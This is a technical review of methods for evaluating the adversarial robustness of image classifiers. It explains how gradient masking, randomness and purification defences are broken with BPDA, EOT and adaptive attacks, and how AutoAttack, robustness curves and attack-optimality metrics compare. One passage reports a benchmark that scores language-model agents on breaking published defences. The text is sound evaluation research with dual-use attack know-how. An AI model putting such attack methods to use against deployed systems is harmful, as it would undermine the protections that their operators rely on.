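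Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2018, gets round this problem. The attack runs the real defence in the forward pass, but replaces the non-differentiable part with a similar smooth function when it computes gradients. For rounding, the identity function works well. If a pixel value of 100 rounds to 96 and the classifier's gradient at 96 is positive, BPDA uses that gradient at 100 and raises the pixel until the rounded value jumps.

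BPDA's effectiveness depends on how closely the substitute matches the part of the model it replaces. Tramèr and colleagues warn against using BPDA for arbitrary functions and recommend it only for parts that are already almost differentiable.

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, added an operator to adversarially trained networks that fits this description. It acts on each internal value a just before an activation function, using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that channel over the training set:

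output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ α·σ, and a otherwise

With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and α = 0.2, the operator changes any value between 0.9 and 1.1 to exactly 1. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little useful information but give an attacker something to exploit. The operator also sets the gradient to zero in that range, so the gradient at 1.05 doesn't indicate that 1.15 would pass through unchanged.

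Adding the operator to the leading CIFAR-10 model raised its AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%. Amini and colleagues knew that the operator masked gradients and ran two checks on a smaller network, both of which suggested a real gain. With α = 0.2, accuracy rose from 57.37% to 60.30% under Square Attack and from 51.56% to 53.56% under an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

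But RobustBench now lists the large model at 73.10%, after a test that ran both versions of Auto-PGD with BPDA. That is 0.61 points below the same network without the operator. The operator raised another network's score from 71.07% to 72.08%, but BPDA then lowered it to 68.94%, and the leaderboard flags neither model.

The Square Attack check was too weak to show whether masking had occurred. On the smaller network without the operator, Square Attack left 57.37% accuracy and Auto-PGD left 49.12%. Masking could therefore weaken Auto-PGD by several points and still leave it stronger than Square Attack, which would also explain why the flag didn't appear.

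The adaptive attack had a different problem. It still used the zero gradients, and it added a penalty for changing values that the operator had blocked. The penalty made the attack less likely to push those values out of the window, where they could have affected the prediction.

### Defences tuned to the suite

Amini and colleagues tried a range of values for α, looking for the highest accuracy under attack without much loss of ordinary accuracy. They measured robustness using Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, the first attack in AutoAttack. A larger α blocks more gradients, so choosing it this way can reward masking as well as robustness. Similarly, a team that tries many designs and keeps the one with the best AutoAttack score may unintentionally select the design that AutoAttack is worst at breaking.

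Tramèr and colleagues state as an informal theorem that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but isn't robust. The remedy is to test the finished defence with attacks that weren't used to design it. For this reason, Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to submit such attacks.

### Transfer from a related model

When a defence adds a component to an existing network, an evaluator can attack the original network and give the altered images to the defended one. This works well if the two networks behave similarly and only the original has useful gradients.

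AutoAttack overstated the robustness of the stable neural ODE, a defence from 2021. A neural ODE computes part of its output by solving a differential equation numerically. The defence's designers added such a block to an adversarially trained network with 66.56% robust accuracy, and the AutoAttack score rose to 71.28%. RobustBench, which flags this model on its leaderboard, reports that combining AutoAttack's examples with Auto-PGD examples made on the original network lowered the score to 64.20%, so AutoAttack alone had missed 708 of the 10,000 images.

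| Model | Network without the component | AutoAttack | Best known | What lowered the score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Not listed | 18.50% | 7.40% | 30 runs of Square Attack | Yes |
| MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD with BPDA | No |
| Stable neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% | Auto-PGD on the original network | Yes |

A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness. Xiao and colleagues tested k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial examples from separately trained copies of the network. Tramèr and colleagues object that two networks with the same architecture can work very differently inside. They say even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time.

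### Randomness and EOT

Some defences add noise, drop pixels or make other random changes before classifying an image. The gradient then differs from one run to the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages it over n independent runs:

∇E[f(x)] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇fᵢ(x)

where fᵢ is the model with its random choices fixed for run i. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 0.1, and the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. A single run gives the correct sign about 60% of the time. Averaging 20 runs raises this to 87%, and an ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign.

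ME-Net, a defence that discards random pixels and reconstructs the image, shows why restarts are no substitute for EOT. The original evaluation used BPDA with many restarts, but each restart still followed noisy gradients. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced the attack with BPDA alone and got 35% robust accuracy on the standard model and 50% on the adversarially trained one. When they added EOT by averaging each gradient over 40 random masks, these fell to 15% and 32%. The same architecture reaches more than 40% with adversarial training alone.

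Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack to random defences in a similar way. They averaged 20 gradients for each Auto-PGD step and 20 outputs for each Square Attack decision. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can undo the error. These are their results at 8/255:

| Defence | Reported | AutoAttack with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| En₅RN | 51.48% | 45.56% |
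| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 52.8% | 26.3% |
| ME-Net, standard | 40.8% | 18.2% |
| JEM-10 | 47.6% | 9.92% |
| JEM-1 | 41.8% | 8.15% |
| JEM-0 | 19.8% | 6.36% |

They also tested the three JEM models at 4/255. In seven of the nine tests, the score fell by more than 10 points. On ME-Net, neither team's attack was better throughout. Croce and Hein got a lower score on the adversarially trained model, and Tramèr and colleagues got a lower one on the standard model. (The networks may not have been identical, and Croce and Hein used only 1,000 images for this defence.)

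Randomness can also make an attack look too strong. Tramèr and colleagues found a classifier that misclassified unaltered images 5–10% of the time because its output varied so much. If a model has a 5% chance of misclassifying an image on each run, it has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 runs, even without an attack. The per-example worst case would count that error as a successful attack. Croce and Hein avoided the problem by averaging each attack's results over five runs and then choosing the best attack for each image.

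### Diffusion purification and optimisation at inference

Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. A purification defence adds some noise to the input, which is meant to drown out the attacker's changes, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. The defence is random and requires a long computation, and storing every step can take more memory than the evaluator has.

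DiffPure, an early defence of this kind, had a reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. To save memory, its evaluation used the adjoint method, which approximates the gradient by solving a related equation. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) cites experiments by Lee and Kim in which this method overstated robustness. Some later attacks instead compute gradients through a version of the purifier with fewer denoising steps.

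*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) computes the exact gradient with checkpointing. The attack saves the image after every denoising step but discards the calculations in between. It then works backward through the steps, recomputing one at a time, so only that step's calculations have to fit in the processor's memory. The attack takes longer because of this recomputation.

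Accuracy on the same type of purifier fell to 45.69% when the attack used exact gradients and 20 random runs per step. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of 45.83%. The true figure may be lower, but the close agreement between the two attacks is good evidence that the original score was about 25 points too high.

Du and colleagues also measured how much the final test depends on chance. They purified each attacked image 50 times and averaged the classifier's outputs. This lowered accuracy from 45.69% to 42.75% under their own attack, but raised it from 55.49% to 61.57% under the earlier DiffAttack. Their attack's exact gradients probably shifted the model's average output, while more of DiffAttack's successes depended on chance in a single run, which averaging removed.

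The original DiffAttack paper had reported 46.88%. Du and colleagues argue that stopping at the first random run that gives a wrong answer, as earlier evaluations did, exaggerates an attack's success. Their objection is reasonable if the defence can average many runs. But if a deployed system purifies each image only once and an attacker can keep trying, an error that occurs by chance still counts as a success for the attacker. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* describes the correct treatment of randomness as an open debate.

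Talluri reports that in 2025 Kassis and colleagues also broke purification defences by correcting the gradients and sampling the randomness properly, even when the defences took a majority vote over several runs.

Some new purification papers still don't use exact gradients. *NADD* (2026) averages over 20 random runs, but leaves the diffusion model out of the gradient when the full gradient is too computationally demanding. *PurSAMERE* (2026) fixes the random seed and gives it to the attacker, which removes the randomness and makes the test easier to interpret, but it relies on BPDA's approximate gradients, with 20 or 200 steps. Taking more steps doesn't correct errors in the direction of an approximate gradient.

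Some purifiers solve an optimisation problem for each image. *TARO* (2026) explains what a white-box attack on them requires. Suppose the purifier repeatedly adjusts an image z to lower some objective J:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η · ∇J(zₜ)

Multiplying a small change in zₜ by I − η·H gives the resulting change in zₜ₊₁, where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. An attack that treats ∇J as a constant leaves out H.

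In a two-pixel image where η·H is 0.5 for the first pixel and 0 for the second, ten purifier steps remove 99.9% of any change to the first pixel and none of any change to the second. An attack that leaves out the Hessian treats both changes as if they survived in full, so it may choose a direction that the purifier will erase.

### Adaptive attacks built by hand

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, nearly all of which had already been tested against adaptive attacks in their original papers. The defences' developers had often reused attacks that broke earlier defences, without considering what the new defence required. Tramèr and colleagues instead read each paper and its code, worked out why the original attacks might have failed, and built the simplest attack that addressed that reason.

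One defence trains a separate detector for each class. A classifier chooses a class, and that class's detector accepts or rejects the image. The original attack fooled the classifier, then raised the highest detector score among the wrong classes. If the classifier calls a cat a dog but the deer detector has the highest score, the attack keeps raising the deer score, although only the dog detector can accept the image.

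Tramèr and colleagues targeted each wrong class in turn, first making the classifier choose it and then raising the score of that class's detector. Robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary images by mistake.

A generative version of the defence has no separate classifier and chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score. The original attack was designed to raise the highest wrong score, but it could do so by raising every score equally, which leaves the predicted class unchanged. Targeting each class in turn, and measuring its score against the highest of the others, lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%. Targeting also allowed a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success.

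Averaging over randomness doesn't help if the attack uses the wrong loss. Another detector adds noise to an image and rejects it if the logits change suspiciously. Ordinary attacks produce images that the model classifies too confidently or that lie too close to the boundary, and the detector catches both. Tramèr and colleagues made each altered image imitate the logits of a real image from another class. The detector caught 17% of these images, and none after they applied EOT to the new loss.

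### Should evaluation be standardised or adaptive?

Tramèr and colleagues want papers to focus on adaptive attacks and put all other results in an appendix. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and two of these kept some accuracy under AutoAttack but none under their own attacks. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to a detector, because it only searches for changes in the predicted class.

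Croce and Hein point to a different weakness, the lack of a test that works without manual tuning. They blame it for overstated robustness even in papers that tried to follow Carlini and colleagues' 2019 evaluation guidelines. The thirteen broken defences support this explanation, since most of their designers had tried an adaptive attack and failed to find the errors.

Ranking models also requires running the same test on each one. Croce and colleagues say that an earlier website, RobustML, relied on volunteers, who submitted attacks too rarely to give a full picture of the field.

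Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test, and Tramèr and colleagues accept standard attacks as a sanity check, but they disagree about how much a good AutoAttack score is worth by itself. The leaderboard suggests that this depends on the model. No further attack has lowered the score of a single, conventional network on the leaderboard by more than 0.13 points. A standard suite is therefore good enough for comparing variants of adversarial training, but supporting a claim that a new component adds robustness requires an attack designed for that component.

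### Automating adaptive attacks

Yao and colleagues' program had already automated some of this work by combining ready-made components. Language models could in principle do more, because they can read a paper, study the code and write a new attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark to test whether they can. Carlini and Tramèr, who had argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated, both worked on it.

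The benchmark contains 75 implementations of defences. The team searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 suitable ones with public code, but got only 46 to run after a few hours' work on each. Those 46 papers supplied 51 of the implementations. The other 24 came from a Google course on evaluating robustness, whose instructors had rewritten published defences to make the code easy to understand. For each defence, an AI agent receives the paper and the code and must produce adversarial images, which the benchmark scores by running the defence on them.

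An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course defences but only 13% of the original research implementations. The agent that did best on the research implementations broke 21% of them and 54% of the course defences. The two sets were based on similar ideas, so much of the difficulty seems to have come from working with untidy research code. Giving the agents a published attack on the same defence didn't help significantly.

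These results date from March 2025 and cover models much older than the current ones. Breaking a defence on the benchmark also doesn't prove that its best version is broken, because the team may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings.

Talluri's AUTO-ART is meant to find suspicious models before a full evaluation. It checks for signs of masked gradients and computes a quick robustness index from how well the model separates classes internally. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations flagged for masking had it, but this figure doesn't measure how many masked models the tool missed. The index ranked models much as AutoAttack did, with a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81, meaning that about nine in ten pairs of models came out in the same order. Screening this way saves time, but agreement with AutoAttack can't reveal the models on which AutoAttack itself is wrong.

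### Checks that reveal a failing attack

An evaluator can often tell that an attack is failing without knowing how to fix it. One check is to increase the budget. At ε = 0.5, which is enough to turn every image grey, no model can do better than guessing. One defence based on error-correcting codes still had a reported accuracy of nearly 40%. Tramèr and colleagues recognised that this was impossibly high, although the defence's designers had taken the falling accuracy as evidence against gradient masking. After they removed a numerically unstable calculation at the end of the network and used a better loss, targeted runs and restarts, accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell from a reported 57% to under 5%.

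Carlini and colleagues' guidelines also recommend checking whether more iterations and restarts lower the score. On an ensemble with a reported accuracy of 48%, tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%, increasing the iterations to 50 reduced it to 20%, and increasing them to 250 reduced it to 10%. Further iterations made no difference, but restarts reduced accuracy to 7%, and a different attack that starts from a misclassified image eventually reduced it to 0%. A score that has stopped falling may therefore show only that one attack method has reached its limit.

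Stronger attacks should do better than weaker ones. If a one-step attack beats PGD, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or an adaptive attack does no better than one that ignores the defence, the supposedly stronger attack probably isn't working. Tramèr and colleagues noticed the last of these problems in the evaluation of a defence that blends each input with random images. The adaptive attack in that evaluation had averaged the final perturbations from several failed attacks. Computing gradients through the blending at every step lowered accuracy from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the network without the defence.

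Large differences between similar attacks can reveal programming errors. In another paper, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and more than 32% of the time with the margin loss. Tramèr and colleagues looked at the code and found that the PGD implementation didn't take the sign of the gradient, so the tiny cross-entropy gradients barely moved the image.

An attack has clearly failed if it raises accuracy. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports this result for a BPDA attack on a diffusion purifier, with 69% accuracy on 100 images after the attack. A second attack ran PGD for 100 iterations on 64 correctly classified images, and the model classified only 14.1% of them correctly afterward. The experiment took two days on two A100 GPUs, even though the purifier used only nine denoising steps. Some of the errors may have been random, because the purifier sometimes spoils an image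 that the model usually classifies correctly.

Tramèr and colleagues had to decide when to stop attacking the class detectors, which still had 11% and 37% robust accuracy. They had no proof that these scores were close to the true values. But the defence was simple and showed no sign of masked gradients, and doubling the PGD steps and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.

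## What does a single number at one perturbation size leave out?

Robust accuracy at 8/255 is the share of images whose nearest adversarial example is more than 8/255 away. An image that breaks at 1/255 counts the same as one that breaks at 7/255, and the score doesn't measure robustness to changes larger than 8/255. A stronger attack can't fix this, because the missing information is about other perturbation sizes.

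### Robustness curves

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the budget. With d(xᵢ) again standing for the untargeted distance of image i (zero if the model is already wrong), the height of the curve at ε is

ρ(ε) = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ d(xᵢ) > ε ]

A minimum-norm attack returns one distance for each image, so a single run gives the whole curve. Robust accuracy at each budget is the share of images whose distance exceeds that budget. In the earlier example with four images, the nearest wrong classes were 4, 7, 9 and 12 away, in units of 1/255, so the curve starts at 100%, drops to 75% at ε = 4, 50% at 7 and 25% at 9, and reaches zero at 12.

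An attack with a fixed budget, such as Auto-PGD, can give the same curve with more computation. Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search for each image. If the attack succeeds at 8/255, the evaluator tries 4/255, and if that fails, 6/255, and so on. Either way, the measured curve is an upper bound on the true one at every budget.

The area under the curve is the average distance to an error. Each image counts towards ρ(ε) until ε reaches its distance d(xᵢ), so it adds d(xᵢ)/N to the area. For the four images, the area is 8.0.

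### Curves that cross

Suppose model A's robust accuracy falls in a straight line from 90% to zero at ε = 10, and model B's falls from 70% to zero at ε = 16.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at ε = 0 | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy at ε = 2 | 72% | 61% |
| Accuracy at ε = 8 | 18% | 35% |
| Area under the whole curve | 4.5 | 5.6 |

The curves cross at about ε = 4.3, so A would rank first on a benchmark with a budget of 2 and B would rank first on one with a budget of 8. B has the larger area under its curve, but only because the area includes budgets up to 16. If the evaluator stops at ε = 5, the areas are 3.4 for A and 3.0 for B, and A stays ahead for any limit below about 8.6. An evaluator who uses the area therefore still has to choose a maximum budget.

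Real curves cross too. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, tested small CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ attacks. These are their results as robust accuracy:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training for provable robustness | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Large margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
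| Large margins in several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 and last at 8/255. Risse and colleagues used only PGD for these curves, so the accuracies may be too high, but the attack alone is unlikely to explain gaps of 10 or 20 points.

Risse and colleagues also proved that two classifiers' robustness curves can cross any number of times. For any two finite sets of perturbation budgets with no budget in common, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers for which one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and less robust at every budget in the second. Testing at three or four budgets therefore does not guarantee which classifier is more robust at the budgets in between, although the curves of real networks are much smoother than the ones in the proof. Of 22 papers on adversarial robustness that they found at three major conferences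 in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one budget.

A curve can also show that a model fits its training budget too closely. Risse and colleagues tested two models, one trained on handwritten digits and one on pictures of clothing, whose curves bend at about the budget used in training. Training may have pushed the decision boundary only just past that distance.

### How large a budget makes sense?

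*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports finding no rigorous justification for the usual ℓ∞ budget of about 0.03. The common argument that the true label should stay the same within the budget would support many other values equally well.

To find a limit that the data places on robustness, Risse and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two images from different classes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, it was 0.88 on MNIST, 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on a set of German traffic signs. Any classifier must start trading accuracy for robustness at half this distance, because the image midway between the two is then within the perturbation budget of both, and a classifier can give it only one label. For the traffic signs, half the distance is about 9/255. Risse and colleagues instead place the start of the trade-off at the full distance.

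These limits are generous, since an image can stop looking like its label long before it turns into another image in the dataset. On CIFAR-10 the conflict starts at about 34/255, yet Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that roughly 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels at 8/255. A crossing between two accuracy curves therefore matters less when it happens at a large perturbation size. Dong and colleagues found that TRADES was more accurate than standard adversarial training at 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. At 0.15, or about 38/255, many of the attacked images may no longer have a clear label.

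### Measuring how good an attack is

A curve is only as reliable as the attack that produced it. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks over all perturbation sizes. They allowed each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image and kept the smallest successful perturbation it found, since many implementations return only the last one.

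For each image, they then took the smallest distance that any of the attacks had found. The curve drawn from these distances is the attack frontier, the best available estimate of the model's true curve. An attack's score, which later work calls the Attack Optimality Index (AOI), compares its area with the frontier's:

AOI = ( ρ(0) · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve ) / ( ρ(0) · ε₀ − area under the frontier )

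Here ε₀ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, and both areas are measured up to that budget. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ has an area of ρ(0) · ε₀ and scores 0, while an attack that matches the frontier scores 1.

The same four images have distances of 4, 7, 9 and 12 on the frontier. An attack that finds 5, 7, 10 and 12 has an area of 8.5 instead of 8, so its AOI is (12 − 8.5)/(12 − 8), or 87.5%. If the last image were 40 away instead of 12, and the attack found that distance exactly, its AOI would rise to 98%, even though it would still be 1 above the best distance on two of the images. Because a single very robust image can make an attack look nearly optimal, an AOI of 99% doesn't mean that the attack's distances are within 1% of the best ones.

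No attack averaged 100% across the models. On CIFAR-10, the best attack under each norm scored 98.4% for ℓ0, 93.2% for ℓ1, 92.9% for ℓ2 and 97.6% for ℓ∞, the last with targeted Auto-PGD. Different attacks were best under different norms, which is a good reason to combine them.

The choice of software mattered as much as the choice of attack. Under ℓ1, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% with its original code and about 26% in another library, which ran five random starts by default and used up its queries before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original code scored 39.1% and a third library's version scored 97%. These two versions used different losses by default, which may explain the gap. An evaluator using Auto-PGD could get a very weak attack or one of the strongest available, depending on the implementation.

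### A suite built for the whole curve

AttackBench gives every attack the same number of queries and scores each separately. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues extended it to suites of attacks. They asked how to divide a fixed number of queries among several minimum-norm attacks so that together they come as close as possible to the frontier.

The pool contains seven attacks, though not every attack works in every norm. One is a new version of Auto-PGD that searches for the smallest change that fools the model. It shrinks its perturbation budget after each success and expands it after each failure, so it doesn't need a separate run for every budget. The pool also includes targeted versions aimed at the nine most likely wrong classes and, for most attacks, five random restarts. Each run can use up to 1,000 queries.

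A greedy program similar to AutoAE builds the suites. At each step it adds a new run or extends an existing one, choosing the change with the largest gain per query. AutoAE measures gain by the number of images newly broken at one budget, while this program uses the rise in average AOI, which covers the whole curve.

Scionis and colleagues saved versions of the suite at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger version contains the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 queries and continue the same run if the result is unclear.

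The experiments used 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. The program built the suites on 17 of the models, and the other 13 were held out for testing. The average AOI on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 points, so the suites carry over well to models they weren't built on. The test was fairly easy, though, because seven of the 13 held-out models come from the same source as a model used to build the suites for the same dataset.

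The finished suites differ greatly in how much they use targeted search. At 12,000 queries, targeted runs take up 5,200 queries under ℓ0 and 4,700 under ℓ2, but only 100 under ℓ∞ and none under ℓ1. Under ℓ∞ and ℓ1, the program selected random restarts over targeted runs.

### How the new suites compare with AutoAttack

AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets for each model and joined the results with straight lines. They also compared the methods at the usual single budgets. The table gives results for the 13 held-out models and the 12,000-query suites.

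| Norm | Average AOI, AutoAttack | Average AOI, new suite | Suite matched or beat AutoAttack's curve | Suite matched or beat AutoAttack at the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

Under ℓ2 at the usual budgets, the suite lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. On one ImageNet model, robust accuracy was 15.5% under the suite and 20.3% under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack had missed errors on at least 48 of the 1,000 images.

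Under ℓ∞, the norm that most papers use, AutoAttack is still slightly better at the usual budget. The suite tied with it on four models and beat it on one, by two images. On the other eight, robust accuracy was 0.1 to 0.9 points higher under the suite than under AutoAttack. This may be because the suite uses so little targeted search, since targeted Auto-PGD is AutoAttack's most effective member on adversarially trained models. The program also selected its attacks for the whole curve, which can make them slightly worse at any particular point.

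Across the whole ℓ∞ curve, the suite leads AutoAttack by only about 0.3 points of AOI, and part of that lead could come from the linear interpolation. Wherever AutoAttack's real curve falls below the straight line between two measured points, the interpolation makes AutoAttack look weaker than it was.

Which method needs fewer queries depends on whether the evaluator wants robustness at one perturbation size or a curve over many. At the usual ℓ∞ perturbation size, AutoAttack used between 192 and 6,691 queries per image on the held-out models, while the largest suite is always allotted 12,000. But AutoAttack needs about 5,000 queries at a perturbation size where attacks succeed on half the images, so ten points on a curve would take roughly 50,000.

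With the nested suites, evaluators can also reject a weak defence early. More queries can only lower a curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older model's curve after 12,000, running the rest can't put the new model ahead. Scionis and colleagues give an example in which this saves two thirds of the work. The conclusion holds only for scores under this suite, because a different attack might lower the older model's curve much further.

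All the attacks in the pool rely on gradients, so the suites aren't suitable for a defence that masks its gradients. k-Winners-Take-All mostly withstood gradient-based attacks, but Square Attack broke it, and a model like it could get a very good curve. A high AOI wouldn't reveal the problem, because the frontier comes from gradient-based attacks too and would have the same error.

### Ranking defences by the whole curve

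Scionis and colleagues also turn the frontier around to rank defences. For each image, they take the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves. The resulting curve is the defence frontier, which describes an imaginary model as robust on every image as the best real one. A model's Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is

DOI = area under the model's curve / area under the defence frontier

Because these areas are average distances, the index is easy to compute by hand. Suppose model P has distances of 4, 9 and 8 on three images, and model Q has 6, 5 and 7. The frontier is the larger distance on each image, 6, 9 and 8, which adds up to 23. P therefore scores 21/23, or 91%, and Q scores 18/23, or 78%.

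Adding model R, with distances of 1, 1 and 20, changes the frontier to 6, 9 and 20. The scores of P and Q fall to 60% and 51%, although neither model has changed. Scores from different pools therefore aren't comparable, but P still ranks above Q because both are divided by the same number. R comes first with 63%, even though a change of 1/255 is enough for an attack on it to succeed on two of the three images.

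A useless classifier can score well on any measure based on average distance. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* for models that classify many noisy copies of an image and come with a proof of robustness up to some radius. They proved that a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an arbitrarily large average radius, given enough noisy copies, because it is right on every image of one class and no change to those images can make it wrong.

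Less extreme models also benefit, because the radius grows steeply as the share of noisy copies that a model gets right approaches 100%. A rise from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the radius as a rise from zero to 76%. Sun and colleagues found that training methods designed for a high average radius improved results on easy images but did worse on hard ones than plain training on noisy images. They then deliberately discarded hard images, made two other changes that favour easy ones, and achieved the highest average radius to date on CIFAR-10. Distances found by an attack don't grow as steeply, so the effect on the DOI should be milder, but a developer who trained for a high DOI would have the same incentive to neglect hard images.

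### How much do rankings change?

Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank the models at each of the ten budgets. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved at least two. These figures probably overstate the problem, because at very small or very large budgets many models have nearly the same accuracy, so a few images out of 1,000 can change several ranks.

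For ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, results at the standard budget are a good guide to the whole curve. Apart from ties, the rankings by DOI and by AutoAttack at 8/255 differ only among the top five models. Scionis and colleagues also found only one pair of models whose ℓ∞ curves cross beyond the usual budget, and that pair was on ImageNet.

The two rankings disagree much more under ℓ2. A model trained against ℓ1 attacks ranks 14th at the usual budget of 0.5 but third by DOI. At 0.5, a model trained against ℓ∞ attacks has 71.1% robust accuracy, while one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together has 58.9%. The second model's accuracy falls more slowly as the budget grows, so it is slightly ahead by DOI, with 60.4% against 59.5%.

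### Robustness in other norms

The choice of norm matters even for linear models. FAB's distance formula is exact for them, so switching from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ divides all of a model's distances by the same constant, which is the sum of the absolute weights divided by their Euclidean length. The constant is 1 for weights (1, 0) and 1.41 for weights (1, 1). The curves of two such models shrink by different amounts, so they can cross under one norm and not under the other, as Risse and colleagues point out.

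In deep networks the differences are much larger. These are the DOI ranks of five of the 20 CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues tested:

| Attacks used in training | Rank in ℓ0 | Rank in ℓ1 | Rank in ℓ2 | Rank in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

Each of the first four models ranks first in the norm it was trained for. The top ℓ∞ model is in the bottom half under every other norm, and training on three norms at once didn't produce the top model in any of them. The models differ in size and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the norm. Two networks of the same design from the same team allow a fairer comparison. The one trained against ℓ2 attacks ranks 5th, 2nd, 1st and 12th in the four norms, and the one trained against ℓ∞ attacks ranks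 19th, 16th, 13th and 9th.

### Robustness to several kinds of change

An attacker may also shift pixels or alter colours, which ℓp norms describe poorly. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Three types use the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Of the other six, one changes colours, two move pixels, two alter the image's JPEG encoding, and one limits the change by a measure of how different two images look to people.

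Averaging raw accuracy over such different attacks would be hard to interpret, because some are much harder to resist than others. Dai and colleagues therefore divide a model's accuracy by that of a reference network trained specifically against the attack in question:

Competitiveness ratio = 100 × (model's accuracy) / (reference network's accuracy)

If a model gets 30% right under one attack where the reference gets 60%, its ratio is 50. If it gets 4% right under another attack where the reference gets 40%, its ratio is 10. Over these two attacks, its average score is 30 and its worst-case score is 10. The reference is a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, so a larger model can score above 100.

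The best average score was 67.76, from a model trained on three norms with extra data. The best worst-case score was 3.30. Since the reference can't be more than 100% accurate, the model with that score got at most 3.3% of images right under at least one attack, while random guessing would get 10%. Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist. On one of them, the elastic attack, no model averaged more than 38.48.

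None of the 16 models had seen all nine types of attack in training, and the attack strengths go up to an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, about three times the usual one. The worst-case score is the lowest of 180 ratios, so one attack at one strength can determine it. These scores show every model has a serious weakness somewhere, but they are too close to zero to rank the models well. The average is more useful for ranking, although it weights the 180 attacks equally, as if an attacker picked among them at random.

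Dai and colleagues also trained their own networks to see what helps. A million synthetic images raised the average score to 69.14, above every model on the leaderboard, but left the worst-case score about the same. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, mainly because of the elastic attack. Larger networks generally did worse than smaller ones. On RobustBench, by contrast, larger networks and more data account for much of the progress under ℓ∞, so some of that progress may not carry over to attacks not used in training.

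Dai and colleagues' evaluation also has gaps. To save time, they used only targeted Auto-PGD and targeted FAB for the ℓp attacks, leaving out Square Attack. Like RobustBench, they accept only deterministic models with useful gradients.

### When a fixed budget is the better choice

A single perturbation budget is enough when the evaluator knows how large a perturbation the attacker can use. If a system rejects any input that differs from a trusted copy by more than 4/255, robustness at 20/255 is irrelevant, and comparing models by the area under a robustness curve that extends that far could lead the evaluator to choose the wrong one.

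At large budgets, the area under the curve can also count mistakes as successes. If an attack has changed what an image shows, a model that still gives the original label is making a mistake, but its area grows. Attacks already change some images this much at 8/255. The best CIFAR-10 models still classify about two thirds of the images correctly at that budget, so a large part of the area under their curves lies at larger budgets, where the labels are even less reliable.

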